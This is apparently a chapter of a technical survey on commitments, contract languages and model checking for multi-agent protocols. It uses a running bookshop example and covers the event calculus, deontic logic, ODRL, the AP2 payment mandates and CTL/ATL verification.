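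Some valid orderings are risky. If the customer pays first, the merchant has the money before promising anything. When the merchant then sends the file, this creates a commitment to send the receipt in return for payment. But under Yolum and Singh's rules, a commitment becomes unconditional only if its antecedent comes true after the commitment is created. The payment came earlier, so the merchant never strictly owes the receipt. Singh's later essay treats any commitment with a true antecedent as unconditional. Under that rule the merchant would owe the receipt, but the customer would still have no claim between paying and receiving the file.

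In *Commitment-based Protocols with Behavioral Rules and Correctness Properties of MAS*, Baldoni, Baroglio and Marengo argue that a protocol sometimes needs to fix an order. For example, a shop may insist on payment before shipment even if it could ship earlier. They therefore add constraints to the commitments, such as that the merchant must commit to sell after the customer commits to buy, and not before. The constraints refer to commitments and facts, not to particular messages, so agents can still choose how to satisfy them.

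### Computing what is owed

To work out which commitments hold after a series of messages, Yolum and Singh use the event calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It describes the world through events and fluents, which are properties that can change over time. Its central rule, slightly simplified, is

HoldsAt(f, t) ← Happens(e, s) ∧ Initiates(e, f, s) ∧ s < t ∧ ¬Clipped(s, f, t).

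In words, fluent f holds at time t if some event e initiated it at an earlier time s and no event in between terminated it. Facts such as "the customer has paid" are fluents, and so are commitments. Three further rules then cover most of a commitment's life:

1. If a debtor owes p unconditionally, an event that makes p true ends the commitment.
2. If a debtor has promised q on condition p, an event that makes p true replaces this promise with an unconditional commitment to q.
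3. If an event makes q true first, the conditional promise ends and no new commitment arises.

Suppose the merchant sends a trial file at time 1. The file now counts as delivered, and the merchant has promised a receipt in return for payment. The customer pays at time 2, so the merchant owes the receipt under the second rule. The merchant sends the receipt at time 3 and no longer owes it under the first rule.

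A planner can use the same rules to find a sequence of messages that leads to a chosen result. Yolum and Singh used one to find runs that end with the file, the payment and the receipt all sent. It found a five-message run that starts with a quote, a four-message run that starts with an acceptance and a three-message run that starts with the file. None starts with the payment, because the planner's input allowed payment only after delivery. If something unexpected happens during a run, an agent can plan again from the current state.

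These calculations assume that the agent's record of events is complete. An agent that has missed a message can apply every rule correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about who owes what.

### Who moves first

Suppose Alice answers the bookshop's offer by promising to pay $12 when the novel arrives. Two commitments are now in force:

- C(shop, Alice, $12, novel)
- C(Alice, shop, novel, $12)

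The shop owes nothing until Alice pays, and Alice owes nothing until the novel arrives, so both can wait forever without breaking a promise. Contractual implication would derive both transfers from this pair of promises, but in the event calculus an event must first make the condition of one promise true.

Singh breaks the deadlock by making one promise conditional on the other. If Alessia wants to know today whether Bob will buy her goods tomorrow, she can offer

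C(Alessia, Bob, C(Bob, Alessia, goods, pay), goods).

As soon as Bob promises to pay on delivery, Alessia must send the goods. When they arrive, Bob must pay. The NetBill quote works the same way, since the merchant promises the file in return for a promise of payment. This breaks the deadlock, but Alessia has to deliver first and rely on Bob to pay.

The fruit traders could do the same with a longer chain. Alice promises Bob the kiwi if she gets the lemon, and Bob promises Carl the mandarin if he gets the kiwi. Carl promises Alice the lemon if she and Bob both make these promises. Once they do, Carl must send the lemon, which obliges Alice to send the kiwi, which obliges Bob to send the mandarin. Carl takes the greatest risk, because he gives up his fruit first and gets the mandarin last. He also has to learn of Alice's promise, although she made it to Bob.

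Baldoni and colleagues criticise nested commitments like Alessia's because she is free not to make the outer promise, so a customer who commits to buy has no assurance that the merchant will commit to sell. They would make it a rule of the protocol that the merchant must commit to sell when the customer commits to buy, and the merchant would accept this rule by taking part. The merchant could still break it, but the customer would know in advance what to expect and could complain if the merchant did not commit.

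### When two honest agents disagree

Singh and Chopra call a group of agents aligned if, whenever one of them concludes that it is the creditor of a commitment, the debtor reaches the same conclusion. Aligned agents may still fail to do what they committed to. Alice and the bookshop can agree about their commitments while each waits for the other to act first, and a debtor can acknowledge a debt but refuse to pay it.

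Some misalignments occur because agents interpret the same message differently. In ordinary commerce, a price quote is usually an offer to sell, but a stockbroker's quote only reports the price of the last known trade. A program that interprets the stockbroker's quote as an offer will conclude that the broker owes it shares.

Misalignment can also arise between agents that interpret every message the same way. Suppose an offer creates the bookshop's commitment and a rejection releases the shop from it. The shop sends an offer, then repeats it just as Alice is rejecting the first copy.

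| Step | Bookshop's record | Alice's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends the offer | Receives the offer |
| 2 | Repeats the offer | Sends a rejection |
| 3 | Receives the rejection | Receives the repeated offer |
| Conclusion | Alice has released the shop | The shop's offer is open |

If Alice changes her mind and pays $12, she will expect a novel that the shop does not think it owes. This happens even though no message is lost and each party receives the other's messages in the order they were sent. The problem is harder with more than two parties because an agent may never see a message that affects what it owes.

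In 2009, Chopra and Singh proposed defining the operations on commitments so that crossing messages do not make the two parties' records disagree. Creating a commitment has no effect if the same commitment has already been in force, so the repeated offer changes neither record and Alice's rejection stands in both. To renew the offer, the shop has to send one that is recognisably new.

The remedy also requires agents to pass on information that affects a debt. If Alice learns that her $12 has reached the shop's bank, she must tell the shop. Otherwise she will conclude that the shop owes her the novel unconditionally, while the shop still considers its promise conditional. If the carrier tells the shop that it has left the novel with Alice's neighbour, the shop must tell Alice, or she will think the shop still owes her the book. The records can differ until these notices arrive, but then they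 agree.

### From commitments to messages

Programmers also have to decide which messages agents send and what each must contain. In 2011 Singh introduced BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, for this purpose. A BSPL protocol, also called an information protocol, does not list permitted sequences. It specifies what information the sender of each message must already have and what new information the message creates. A bookshop's protocol might look like this:

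| Message | Sender must already have | Message creates |
|---|---|---|
| Offer (shop to Alice) | – | offer number, title, price |
| Accept (Alice to shop) | offer number, title, price | decision |
| Reject (Alice to shop) | offer number, title, price | decision |
| Pay (Alice to shop) | offer number, price | payment |
| Deliver (shop to Alice) | offer number, title | delivery |

Each offer number can have only one decision, so Alice cannot both accept and reject the same offer. She cannot pay before she receives an offer, because she would have no price to put in the message. A shop that wants to be paid first can add the payment to the information it needs before delivering. Each agent can check these conditions against its own record, so the protocol works even if the network delivers messages out of order. The offer number also removes the confusion over the repeated offer. If Alice rejects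 offer 1 while offer 2 is on its way, both parties will conclude that only offer 2 is open.

BSPL does not specify who owes what. Chopra and Singh's language Cupid, published in 2015, does so by defining commitments in terms of recorded events. For example, an offer might create the shop's commitment, payment within ten days might detach it, and delivery within five days of payment might discharge it. Cupid translates this definition into database queries. A shop with a thousand open offers can use these queries to list the novels it must deliver, the offers that expired because nobody paid in time, and the deliveries that are overdue.

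Each agent runs such queries on its own records, so the results are aligned only if every agent concerned receives the necessary information. *Tosca* (2017) presents a method for automatically generating information protocols from a specification of commitments. Its main result is that the generated protocols support alignment, so a designer doesn't have to work out by hand who must notify whom.

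Recent tools use these protocols to program whole agents. *Orpheus* (Baldoni, Christie and colleagues, 2025) generates an adapter from a protocol written in BSPL, which gives agents a simple way to send messages based on the current state of the protocol. The agents are written in Jason, a programming language for agents with beliefs, goals and plans. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) adds commitments, so that an agent can reason about them together with its goals. These tools bring back beliefs and intentions as part of the agent's own decision-making. A bookshop's agent can use them to decide which order to fill first, while Alice can still judge from the messages and deliveries alone whether the shop has kept its promise.

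## Languages for contracts, obligations and remedies

A commitment records that the bookshop owes Alice a novel, but not what she can claim if the novel arrives late or never. A contract can specify that in advance. Suppose Alice pays the $12 when she orders, and the contract requires the bookshop to deliver by Friday, refund 10 per cent if the novel is late, and refund the full price if it is never delivered.

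The two refunds are secondary duties, which arise only when the shop breaks another duty. Commercial contracts combine such duties with other terms that a single promise lacks. Most of the examples below come from a contract for internet services that Governatori and Milosevic analyse in *Dealing with contract violations*. The prohibition comes from a contract for the sale of meat in *Symboleo*, by Sharifi, Parvizimosaed and colleagues.

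| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Permission | The purchaser may charge $100 for each hour that a service is late |
| Prohibition | Neither party may disclose the contract until six months after it ends |
| Power | The supplier can end the contract after three late payments |
| Deadline | The supplier must provide a service within one day of the order |
| Exception | Premium customers get a 5% discount, but not on promotions |
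| Secondary duty | A supplier who does not replace a faulty service within three days must refund the price and pay $1,000 |

A power differs from a permission because using it changes what the parties owe each other.

The bookshop's clause also needs a final date, after which the parties treat the book as undelivered. If that date is the following Friday, the shop owes $1.20 for a book that arrives between the two Fridays and $12 for one that hasn't arrived by the second.

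### Chisholm's puzzle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) defines deontic logic as the branch of symbolic logic that studies notions such as obligatory, permissible and forbidden. In its standard form, O p means that p ought to be the case. This is true if p holds in every ideal world, where all is as it should be. An axiom excludes conflicting obligations, so O p and O ¬p cannot both be true.

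In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. These four statements seem consistent, but standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from them. The bookshop can get into the same position. Let d stand for "the shop delivers by Friday" and r for "the shop pays a refund":

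1. O d: the shop ought to deliver by Friday.
2. O(d → ¬r): it ought to be that if the shop delivers by Friday, it pays no refund.
3. ¬d → O r: if the shop doesn't deliver by Friday, it ought to pay a refund.
4. ¬d: the shop doesn't deliver by Friday.

The first two statements imply O ¬r, and the last two imply O r.

If obligations are defined by what happens in an ideal world, a duty to pay refunds for late books cannot hold, because every book arrives on time in that world. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) concludes that a logic needs degrees of imperfection. Late delivery with a refund would then rank below delivery on time but above late delivery without a refund.

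The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why simpler repairs fail. Rewriting the third statement as O(¬d → r) removes the contradiction, but the new statement follows from O d alone, as does "it ought to be that if the shop is late, it keeps all the money". The formula therefore no longer expresses a remedy. Dropping the axiom against conflicting obligations is worse, because O r and O ¬r together then imply that everything is obligatory. If a contract omits the second statement, there is no contradiction, but the logic still derives O(d ∧ r), a duty both to deliver on time and to pay for being late.

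José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed separate operators for ideal and actual obligations. The shop's ideal obligation is to deliver on time and pay no refund, but because it will be late, its actual obligation is to pay. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, both are ordinary obligations that hold at different times. This reading fits contracts well, since the duty to deliver by Friday applies until Friday and the duty to refund applies afterwards. The puzzle is still used to test new systems. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), for example, accepts a derived obligation only if it is consistent with the known facts.

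### Chains of duties and repairs

Governatori and Milosevic don't try to resolve every version of the puzzle. They use a connective, ⊗, that puts duties in order. O A ⊗ O B means that A is obligatory and that, if A doesn't happen, B becomes obligatory as its repair. The bookshop's clause takes two rules:

- paid ⊢ O(deliver by Friday) ⊗ O(deliver by the following Friday) ⊗ O(refund $12)
- paid, late ⊢ O(refund $1.20)

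Here "late" means that the book arrived between the two Fridays. If the contract were instead written as a single chain (deliver on time, otherwise deliver late and refund $1.20, otherwise refund $12), a shop that delivered on Monday but withheld the $1.20 would fail at the second step. Alice could then keep the book and claim the full $12.

A program can also build chains from separate clauses. In an example from *Modelling Contracts Using RuleML* by Governatori and Rotolo (2004), one rule obliges a customer to pay within seven days of an invoice, and another obliges anyone who misses that deadline to pay with interest. The program joins them into one rule, "pay within seven days ⊗ pay with interest", and deletes any rule that this makes redundant. A permission can only come last in a chain, because nobody can violate a permission, so there is nothing to repair.

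Governatori and Rotolo handle exceptions with defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. Suppose the contract excuses late delivery during a postal strike. One rule makes a shop that delivers late owe $1.20. A second exempts shops affected by a strike, and it has priority over the first. To prove that the shop owes the money, the program must find an applicable rule with that conclusion and show that every opposing rule either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger one.

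This method computes which duties are in force, whether clauses conflict, and which further clauses follow from those in the text. It does not track time. Governatori and Milosevic use a single symbol for "replacement occurred within 3 days", so another program has to check the dates and report whether this happened. They connect their logic to a separate language for monitoring events.

### Contract languages with defined meanings

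Prisacariu and Schneider, in *CL*, make the remedy part of the obligation. They write O_C(a) for a duty to perform action a, with clause C taking effect if the debtor doesn't. The expression [a]C means that C must hold after someone performs a. Let d be delivery, t the refund of $1.20 and f the refund of $12, and let each step of time last a week. The clause becomes

O_C(d), where C = O_D(d) ∧ [d]O(t) and D = O(f).

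The shop must deliver in the first week. If it doesn't, C applies in the second week, and the shop must then deliver or pay the full refund. If it delivers in the second week, it owes $1.20. The remedy takes effect only in the step after the violation, so the duty to deliver on time and the duty to pay for lateness never apply at the same time. This is how CL avoids Chisholm's contradiction.

CL is decidable, so a program can in principle answer any question that translates into whether a CL formula can be true. In *Abstract Specification of Legal Contracts*, Prisacariu and Schneider list some useful ones: whether the contract contradicts itself, whether any clause is superfluous, what each party owes, and whether the contract protects a given party's interests. They limit what CL can express to make this automatic analysis possible. CL has no arithmetic, so "refund 10 per cent" is just the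 name of an action. A duty must also be met in the same step in which it applies, which is why the example uses whole weeks. Expressing "at any time before Friday" with shorter steps would require a longer formula.

Symboleo is closer to the structure of legal documents. It writes an obligation with the same four parts as a commitment and adds a trigger that brings it into existence. The clause needs four obligations, all owed by the shop to Alice:

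| Obligation | Trigger | Antecedent | Consequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | – | – | Deliver by Friday |
| O2 | Shop violates O1 | – | Deliver by the following Friday |
| O3 | Shop violates O1 | Book arrives by the following Friday | Refund 10% of the price |
| O4 | Shop violates O2 | – | Refund the price |

Symboleo can calculate the 10 per cent, and it also has powers, which CL lacks. In the meat contract, the seller may suspend delivery if the buyer pays late, until the money and interest arrive, and the buyer may end the contract if delivery is more than ten days late. Each obligation, power and contract passes through defined states such as "in effect", "suspended" and "violated", so a program with a complete record of events can work out who is in breach at any moment.

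### Contracts built from small parts

Financial engineers often need to know what a contract is worth. Peyton Jones, Eber and Seward (2000), in *Composing contracts*, introduced a small set of combinators, operations that build large contracts out of smaller ones, and defined the value of a contract in terms of the values of its parts. In the version that UT Austin's *Finance Combinators* lists, "zero" is a contract with no rights or obligations, "one" pays a unit of a currency, "scale" multiplies a payment, "cond" chooses between two contracts according to an observable fact, and "at" delays a contract until a given time. Alice's right to a refund is

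at F (cond onTime zero (cond late (scale 1.20 (one USD)) (scale 12 (one USD)))),

where F is the following Friday. If the shop expects 90% of its books to arrive on time, 8% to arrive late and 2% never to arrive, this right costs it on average 0.08 × $1.20 + 0.02 × $12, or about 34 cents per order. Neither the logics nor Symboleo can produce this figure without an added model of probabilities. But the expression contains no duty to deliver. Delivery is only a fact that determines a payment, so the shop cannot be in breach of anything except the payment itself.

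In 2006 Jesper Andersen, Fritz Henglein and colleagues applied the idea to commercial contracts in which parties exchange goods as well as money. *Literature Review* (2019), a survey of contract languages, describes their two basic contracts as success, when the parties have met all obligations, and failure, when one has defaulted. Larger contracts combine transfers in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. The bookshop's clause has three alternatives:

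- deliver by Friday, then success;
- deliver by the following Friday, refund $1.20, then success;
- after the following Friday, refund $12, then success.

After each event, a program replaces the contract with what remains of it. If the book arrives on Monday, the remaining contract is "refund $1.20, then success". The remainder clearly shows what each party still has to do, and is itself a contract that the program can analyse.

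However, with plain alternatives, a shop that keeps the book and returns the money fulfils the contract just as fully as one that delivers. With Governatori's chains, the refund repairs a breach but does not erase it. The amounts paid are the same, but the difference matters if another clause counts breaches, like the one that lets a supplier end the contract after three late payments. With plain alternatives, the contract's author has to record lateness separately.

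### Agreements to share resources

Ordinary access rules in computer systems only grant or deny permission. In 2002 Babak Sadighi Firozabadi and Marek Sergot argued that this is too weak for coalitions whose members each control their own resources. If a laboratory only permits a partner to use its computers, it can refuse every request without breaking a promise. They therefore defined an entitlement, which combines permission with a duty on the resource's controller to grant access on request. The controller can still violate this duty, so their design includes a server that tracks which members have honoured their agreements. In 2004, with Anna Squicciarini and Elisa Bertino, they extended the approach to contracts for a total amount of a resource over a period, such as 100 hours of processor time in a month. Under such a contract, refusing one request need not be a breach if enough of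 the month remains to supply the hours still owed.

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard since 2018, is a common format for the terms of agreements. An ODRL agreement names the parties and contains permissions, prohibitions and duties. Each can have constraints, such as an end date or a permitted purpose. A duty can have a "consequence", a further duty that applies if the party doesn't fulfil the first.

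ODRL requires the party to fulfil the original duty as well as the consequence. That works for a duty to delete a file, since a late deletion still achieves its purpose. But if the bookshop has a duty to deliver by Friday, it cannot fulfil that duty on Monday, so it could never remedy the breach. The policy's author has to separate the duty to deliver from its deadline. ODRL also explains its terms mainly in prose rather than formal logic, so two programs could evaluate the same policy differently.

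ODRL is widely used in data spaces, networks in which organisations share data under agreed conditions. Under the Dataspace Protocol, a provider publishes an offer containing an ODRL policy. The consumer can accept it or propose other terms, and the two programs exchange messages until they finalise an agreement or one of them terminates the negotiation. The agreement records the policy both sides accepted, and the data transfer begins only once it is final. After the transfer, the provider depends on the consumer to respect conditions such as "for research only".

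### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with the narrower problem of how a merchant can know that Alice authorised her agent's purchase. An earlier version used an "intent mandate" for her conditions and a "cart mandate" for her approval of a particular cart. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces these with a checkout mandate, which the merchant checks, and a payment mandate, which goes to the provider of the payment credential and others who process the payment. Each mandate has an open form that contains the user's constraints and a closed form that approves a specific purchase.

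Suppose Alice wants her agent to buy the novel for at most $12 while she is asleep.

1. The agent drafts open mandates with these constraints. Alice reviews and signs them on a trusted screen, which must not itself use a language model. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. The agent chooses a shop, which signs a description of the checkout.
3. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a cryptographic hash of this description, so any later change to the price or the title would be detectable.
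4. The shop and the credential provider check the signatures and test the purchase against Alice's constraints. Ordinary deterministic code has to do this, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation.
5. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

If Alice is present, she signs the closed mandates herself and the open ones are unnecessary.

An agent could try to use one open mandate for several purchases, much as Bob tried to pay for two lemons with one kiwi. The specification forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, which might break this rule, so Alice is safe only if another party tracks how many times the mandate is used.

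The mandates prove what Alice authorised and what the shop offered. AP2 does not prescribe what the checkout contains, so the shop could include the refund clause, but AP2 has no rule for deciding whether a late delivery triggers it. Mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification does not define a procedure for resolving it.

### From legal prose to formal terms

Whichever of these languages is used, someone still has to decide what the contract means. The bookshop's clause doesn't specify whether leaving the book with a neighbour counts as delivery, or whether a shop that has already paid $1.20 for lateness can deduct it from a later full refund. The law fills some gaps. Sharifi and colleagues note that contract law usually lets an injured party end a contract after a serious breach, even if the text grants no such power. A program that recognises only the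 written powers would wrongly treat the contract as still in force.

Other gaps are deliberate. Parties write "within a reasonable time" when listing every circumstance would take too much work, or when they could not agree on a number. A court can later decide what was reasonable in light of what happened. Replacing the phrase with "within 14 days" makes it computable but changes what the parties agreed to.

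Even experts translate the same legal text into different formal rules. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of Australian copyright law. Only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning, rising to between 26% and 53% after the coders agreed on a common vocabulary.

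Horner and colleagues tested language models on the complaint-handling rules in Australia's telecommunications code. OpenAI's o3 produced 57 rules, of which 36 fully matched one of the 52 in an expert translation. The models distinguished obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly every time, and their errors were mostly in the conditions. Some of the mismatches weren't errors. For example, some models included the code's requirement that a company explain its priorities to customers who ask for urgent treatment, which the experts had left out.

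In late 2024 Zitouni, Anda and colleagues, in *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts*, had GPT-4o translate a contract for the sale of a computer into Symboleo. The contract let the customer cancel or take 5% off the price if delivery was late. The severity-weighted error total fell from 177 with no help to 64 when the prompt included three worked examples. Today's models are much stronger than those in either study, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. But better models will not remove the disagreement among experts, because it concerns what the text means.

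Newer tests outside law show that plausible output can still be wrong. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) asked 24 models to state formally what a program requires and guarantees. The models misread subtle wording in some answers that looked correct, and automatically generated tests caught errors that human-written tests had missed. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), 25 open-weight models wrote specifications of software systems from prose. With the most successful of four prompting methods, 56 of 650 attempts passed an automatic check. No attempts passed with the other three, partly because of missing files and similar technical failures.

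One way to reduce the risk is to translate less. *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (2025) describes a method in which a person translates a contract template into Symboleo once, and the parties then adapt it in a restricted form of English that software converts automatically. The person translating can also test the translation on sample histories. Legalese's *Module 6*, a tutorial for the contract language L4, does this for an invoice due within 30 days. When the buyer pays on day 35, the program does not count the payment and requires the buyer to pay again with a 10% fee, which few sellers would intend. For the bookshop, the histories should include one in which the book arrives on Monday and the shop withholds the $1.20, because even the faulty single chain gives the right result when the book arrives on time, arrives late and the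 shop pays the refund, or never arrives.

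## Verifying a protocol before agents use it

Model checking automatically tests whether all possible runs of a system satisfy a stated property, and designers can apply it before any agent uses the protocol. Testing a contract on sample histories, by contrast, finds only the faults that someone thought to test for. A model checker, the program that does the checking, needs a model of the protocol and a property written in logic. If the property fails, the program can usually produce a run that violates it.

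### A purchase with five states

The model lists the states the system can reach and the moves between them. In a simplified purchase, the bookshop makes an offer, and then Alice can pay and the shop can deliver, in either order. Alice and the shop choose their moves at the same time, and each may wait.

| State | Alice's moves | Shop's moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | wait | wait, offer | Start, Offered |
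| Offered | wait, pay | wait, deliver | Offered, Paid, Delivered, Complete |
| Paid | wait | wait, deliver | Paid, Complete |
| Delivered | wait, pay | wait | Delivered, Complete |
| Complete | wait | wait | Complete |

The designer then writes the property in a temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Computation tree logic (CTL) uses A for "on every run" and E for "on some run", followed by G for "always" or F for "now or later". The property "whenever payment has been made, delivery eventually follows" becomes

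AG(paid → AF delivered).

To break this property, a run must reach a state where Alice has paid and then avoid delivery forever. The program starts with the states in which the shop has not delivered: Start, Offered and Paid. It removes any state from which every move leads out of this set, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here it removes none, because both parties can wait in all three states. Alice has paid in the state Paid, which is reachable, so the program reports the counterexample

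Start → Offered → Paid → Paid → Paid → …

in which the shop takes the money and waits forever.

A designer could respond by deleting the shop's option to wait after payment. Paid would then lead only to Complete, the search would remove Paid from the set, and the property would hold. But the shop's actual program could still wait. The weaker property AG(paid → EF delivered) holds without any change to the model, but it requires only that delivery remain possible after payment, so it does not guarantee that Alice receives her order.

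### What a commitment means in the model

These formulas cover payment and delivery, but not what the shop owes. Many earlier researchers represented a commitment as a variable in the model. Bentahar, El-Menshawy and colleagues (2012), in *Communicative Commitments*, object that such a variable has no connection to the commitment's content. Their logic, CTLC, extends CTL with one operator for commitments and another for their fulfilment.

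In CTLC, each agent has a local state, and a state of the whole system combines all the local ones. Two agents who can communicate share a variable that serves as their channel. For a commitment from the shop to Alice, a state t is accessible from a state s under four conditions:

- the system can get from s to t;
- the shop's local state is the same in both;
- in t, Alice's copy of the shared variable has the value that the shop's copy had in s, so the message has arrived;
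- Alice's other variables have not changed.

The shop is committed in s to delivering the novel if the novel is delivered in every state accessible from s. It has fulfilled the commitment in t if t is accessible from a state where the commitment holds. The system can also move from s to states that are not accessible in this sense, including those where the shop breaks its promise. The commitment can be violated if some run reaches a state where it holds and then continues forever without the shop fulfilling it.

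Oddly, this definition makes the shop "committed" to anything that is true in all accessible states, including every logical truth. The channel variable also has no connection to the content of the promise, so when building the model, the designer has to make the accessible states the ones where the shop delivers.

CTLC also implies that a commitment is still in force when it is fulfilled. El Kholy, El Menshawy and colleagues (2015) reject this in *Formal Specification and Automatic Verification of Conditional Commitments*, because a customer who promised a merchant $500 and transferred it would still owe $500. In their revised logic, the commitment must have ended by the time it counts as fulfilled.

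El Kholy and colleagues also add commitments with an antecedent, such as a pharmacist's promise to provide medicine if the patient shows a prescription and pays. On the simplest definition, the pharmacist must provide the medicine in every accessible state where the patient has done both. If there is no such state, the definition is satisfied automatically, even though the promise can never take effect. They therefore define a "strong" commitment, which also requires at least one accessible state where the antecedent holds.

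The two logics differ on when a commitment is violated. Under CTLC, the bookshop that waits forever violates its commitment. El Kholy and colleagues count a commitment as violated only once no possible run can fulfil it, so if there is no deadline, a shop that could still deliver never violates its commitment.

### Trillions of states

Both teams built their methods into MCMAS, a model checker for systems of several agents. The designer describes each agent's local states, actions and their effects, and MCMAS combines the agents. To find the states where a commitment holds, the extended program collects the states where the promised condition is false, then finds every state from which at least one of these is accessible. The commitment holds in all the remaining states.

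The main obstacle is state explosion. A system described by 40 yes-or-no facts can have up to 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion, and each additional fact doubles that maximum. MCMAS stores sets of states as decision diagrams, which are compact charts of yes-or-no tests, instead of listing each state. The set of states where Alice has paid could contain half of the 1.1 trillion, but its diagram needs only one test.

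Bentahar and colleagues proved that adding commitments to CTL does not raise the complexity class of model checking. If the states are listed explicitly, model checking takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. If the input describes only the separate agents, the problem is PSPACE-complete, because combining the agents can produce exponentially many states.

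Their case study is an Irish insurer's procedure for car damage claims. Its six agents include the insurer, a policyholder, a call centre and a repairer. One property is that whenever a policyholder reports an accident and the claim is valid, the call centre eventually commits to assigning a garage. El Kholy and colleagues tested their version on the NetBill purchase protocol. Both teams then increased the number of agents.

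| Case study | Agents | Reachable states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 6 | 41 | 1 second |
| Insurance claims | 24 | 2.7 million | 49 seconds |
| Insurance claims | 48 | 6.9 trillion | 4 hours |
| NetBill | 3 | 12 | 0.02 seconds |
| NetBill | 12 | 20,736 | 0.4 seconds |
| NetBill | 30 | 62 billion | 19 seconds |

The largest insurance model needed only 132 megabytes of memory, so the diagrams work. The NetBill figures are weaker evidence, because the number of states for 30 agents is exactly 12¹⁰, which is what ten independent purchases would produce. If the purchases are independent, a designer could check just one. Thirty agents competing for the same stock would be a harder test.

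### Is the contract good for its parties?

Model checkers can also test contracts. *Model Checking Correctness Properties of Electronic Contracts* (Solaiman, Molina-Jimenez and Shrivastava, 2003) lists correctness requirements for contracts that a computer executes. *Model Checking Contracts* (Pace, Prisacariu and Schneider) translates a conventional contract into the contract language CL and checks its properties with a standard tool.

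A contract can meet all such requirements and still be a bad deal for a participant. Desai, Narendra and Singh (2008), in *Checking Correctness of Business Contracts via Commitments*, represent a contract as a set of commitments and consider each participant's preferences. They call a contract safe for a participant if taking part would not leave it worse off, and beneficial if the participant would be better off. These properties resemble individual rationality, but a contract can lead to many outcomes, so a program that checks it has to consider more than the one the parties have in mind.

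Suppose Alice wants the $12 novel as a birthday present. It is worth $15 to her by Friday and $5 afterwards. The refund clause is unchanged.

| What the shop does | Alice's gain |
|---|---|
| Delivers on time | $15 − $12 = $3 |
| Delivers late and refunds $1.20 | $5 + $1.20 − $12 = −$5.80 |
| Never delivers and refunds $12 | $0 |
| Never delivers and refunds nothing | −$12 |

The contract is not safe for Alice even if the shop pays every refund it owes, because a late book leaves her worse off than no book. A clause that let her refuse a late book and get all her money back would fix this. The contract would still not guarantee her a benefit, since she might end up with only her $12. The last row counts against the contract only if the check includes shops that ignore the refund clause.

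A debtor, by contrast, needs to know whether it will be able to keep its promises. In 2013 Akın Günay and Pınar Yolum called a protocol feasible for an agent if it owns the resources it needs or others have committed to provide them in time. Dana, the supplier with no stock, can therefore safely promise Alice a lemon if Carl is due to deliver one to Dana first and keeps his word.

### Protocols that lose something when combined

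Designers often build a large protocol from smaller ones that they have already checked. In 2015 Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues proved in *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols* that the combination can fail to be verifiable even when every part is. A protocol is verifiable if the parties can tell from the events they observe whether the others have kept their commitments.

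Suppose a shop promises to deliver goods to a customer in return for payment. Both see the offer and the payment, but only the customer and the courier see the delivery. When the sale and delivery protocols are combined, the customer knows that the shop has kept its promise, but the shop does not. An ordinary model checker would not detect this problem, because it examines the state of the whole system, which includes the delivery.

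The proposed repair adds a message in which the courier claims to have delivered the goods. Baldoni and colleagues treat this claim as a dialectical commitment, a commitment to the truth of a statement, so the courier is accountable if it is false. Their algorithm looks for every relevant event that some participant cannot observe, picks a participant who can observe it, and adds a claim by that participant. The repair requires all participants to accept such claims as equivalent to the events themselves, so a false claim discharges the shop's commitment just as a real delivery would and leaves a complaint against the courier.

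### What a group can bring about

CTL can express that delivery happens on every run or on some run. Alice may want to know whether she can secure it herself, whatever the shop does. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) for such questions. It replaces A and E with ⟨⟨group⟩⟩, which means that the group has a strategy that works against every possible behaviour of everyone else. In the five-state purchase:

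| Formula | Meaning | True at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F delivered | Alice can secure delivery | No |
| ⟨⟨shop⟩⟩F delivered | The shop can secure delivery | Yes |
| ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩G ¬(paid ∧ ¬delivered) | Alice can avoid being out of pocket without a book | Yes |
| ⟨⟨shop⟩⟩G ¬(delivered ∧ ¬paid) | The shop can avoid having delivered without being paid | Yes |
| ⟨⟨Alice, shop⟩⟩F(paid ∧ delivered) | Together they can complete the purchase | Yes |

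Alice protects herself by paying only after delivery, and the shop protects itself by delivering only after payment. If both do this, they stay in the state Offered forever. The logic separates what the parties could achieve together from what each can guarantee alone.

To check ⟨⟨shop⟩⟩F delivered, a program starts with the states Delivered and Complete. It adds every state where the shop has a move that leads into the set whatever Alice does. It first adds Offered and Paid, where the shop can deliver, and then Start, where the shop can make an offer. For ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F delivered, it adds no states, because the shop can respond to any move of hers by waiting.

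Model checking ATL is fast if the states are listed explicitly, and the model checker MCMAS supports it. But this method assumes that every agent can see the whole state. If agents see only part of the state and can remember everything they have seen, model checking is undecidable. Limiting agents to strategies based on what they currently observe makes it decidable, though harder than with full information.

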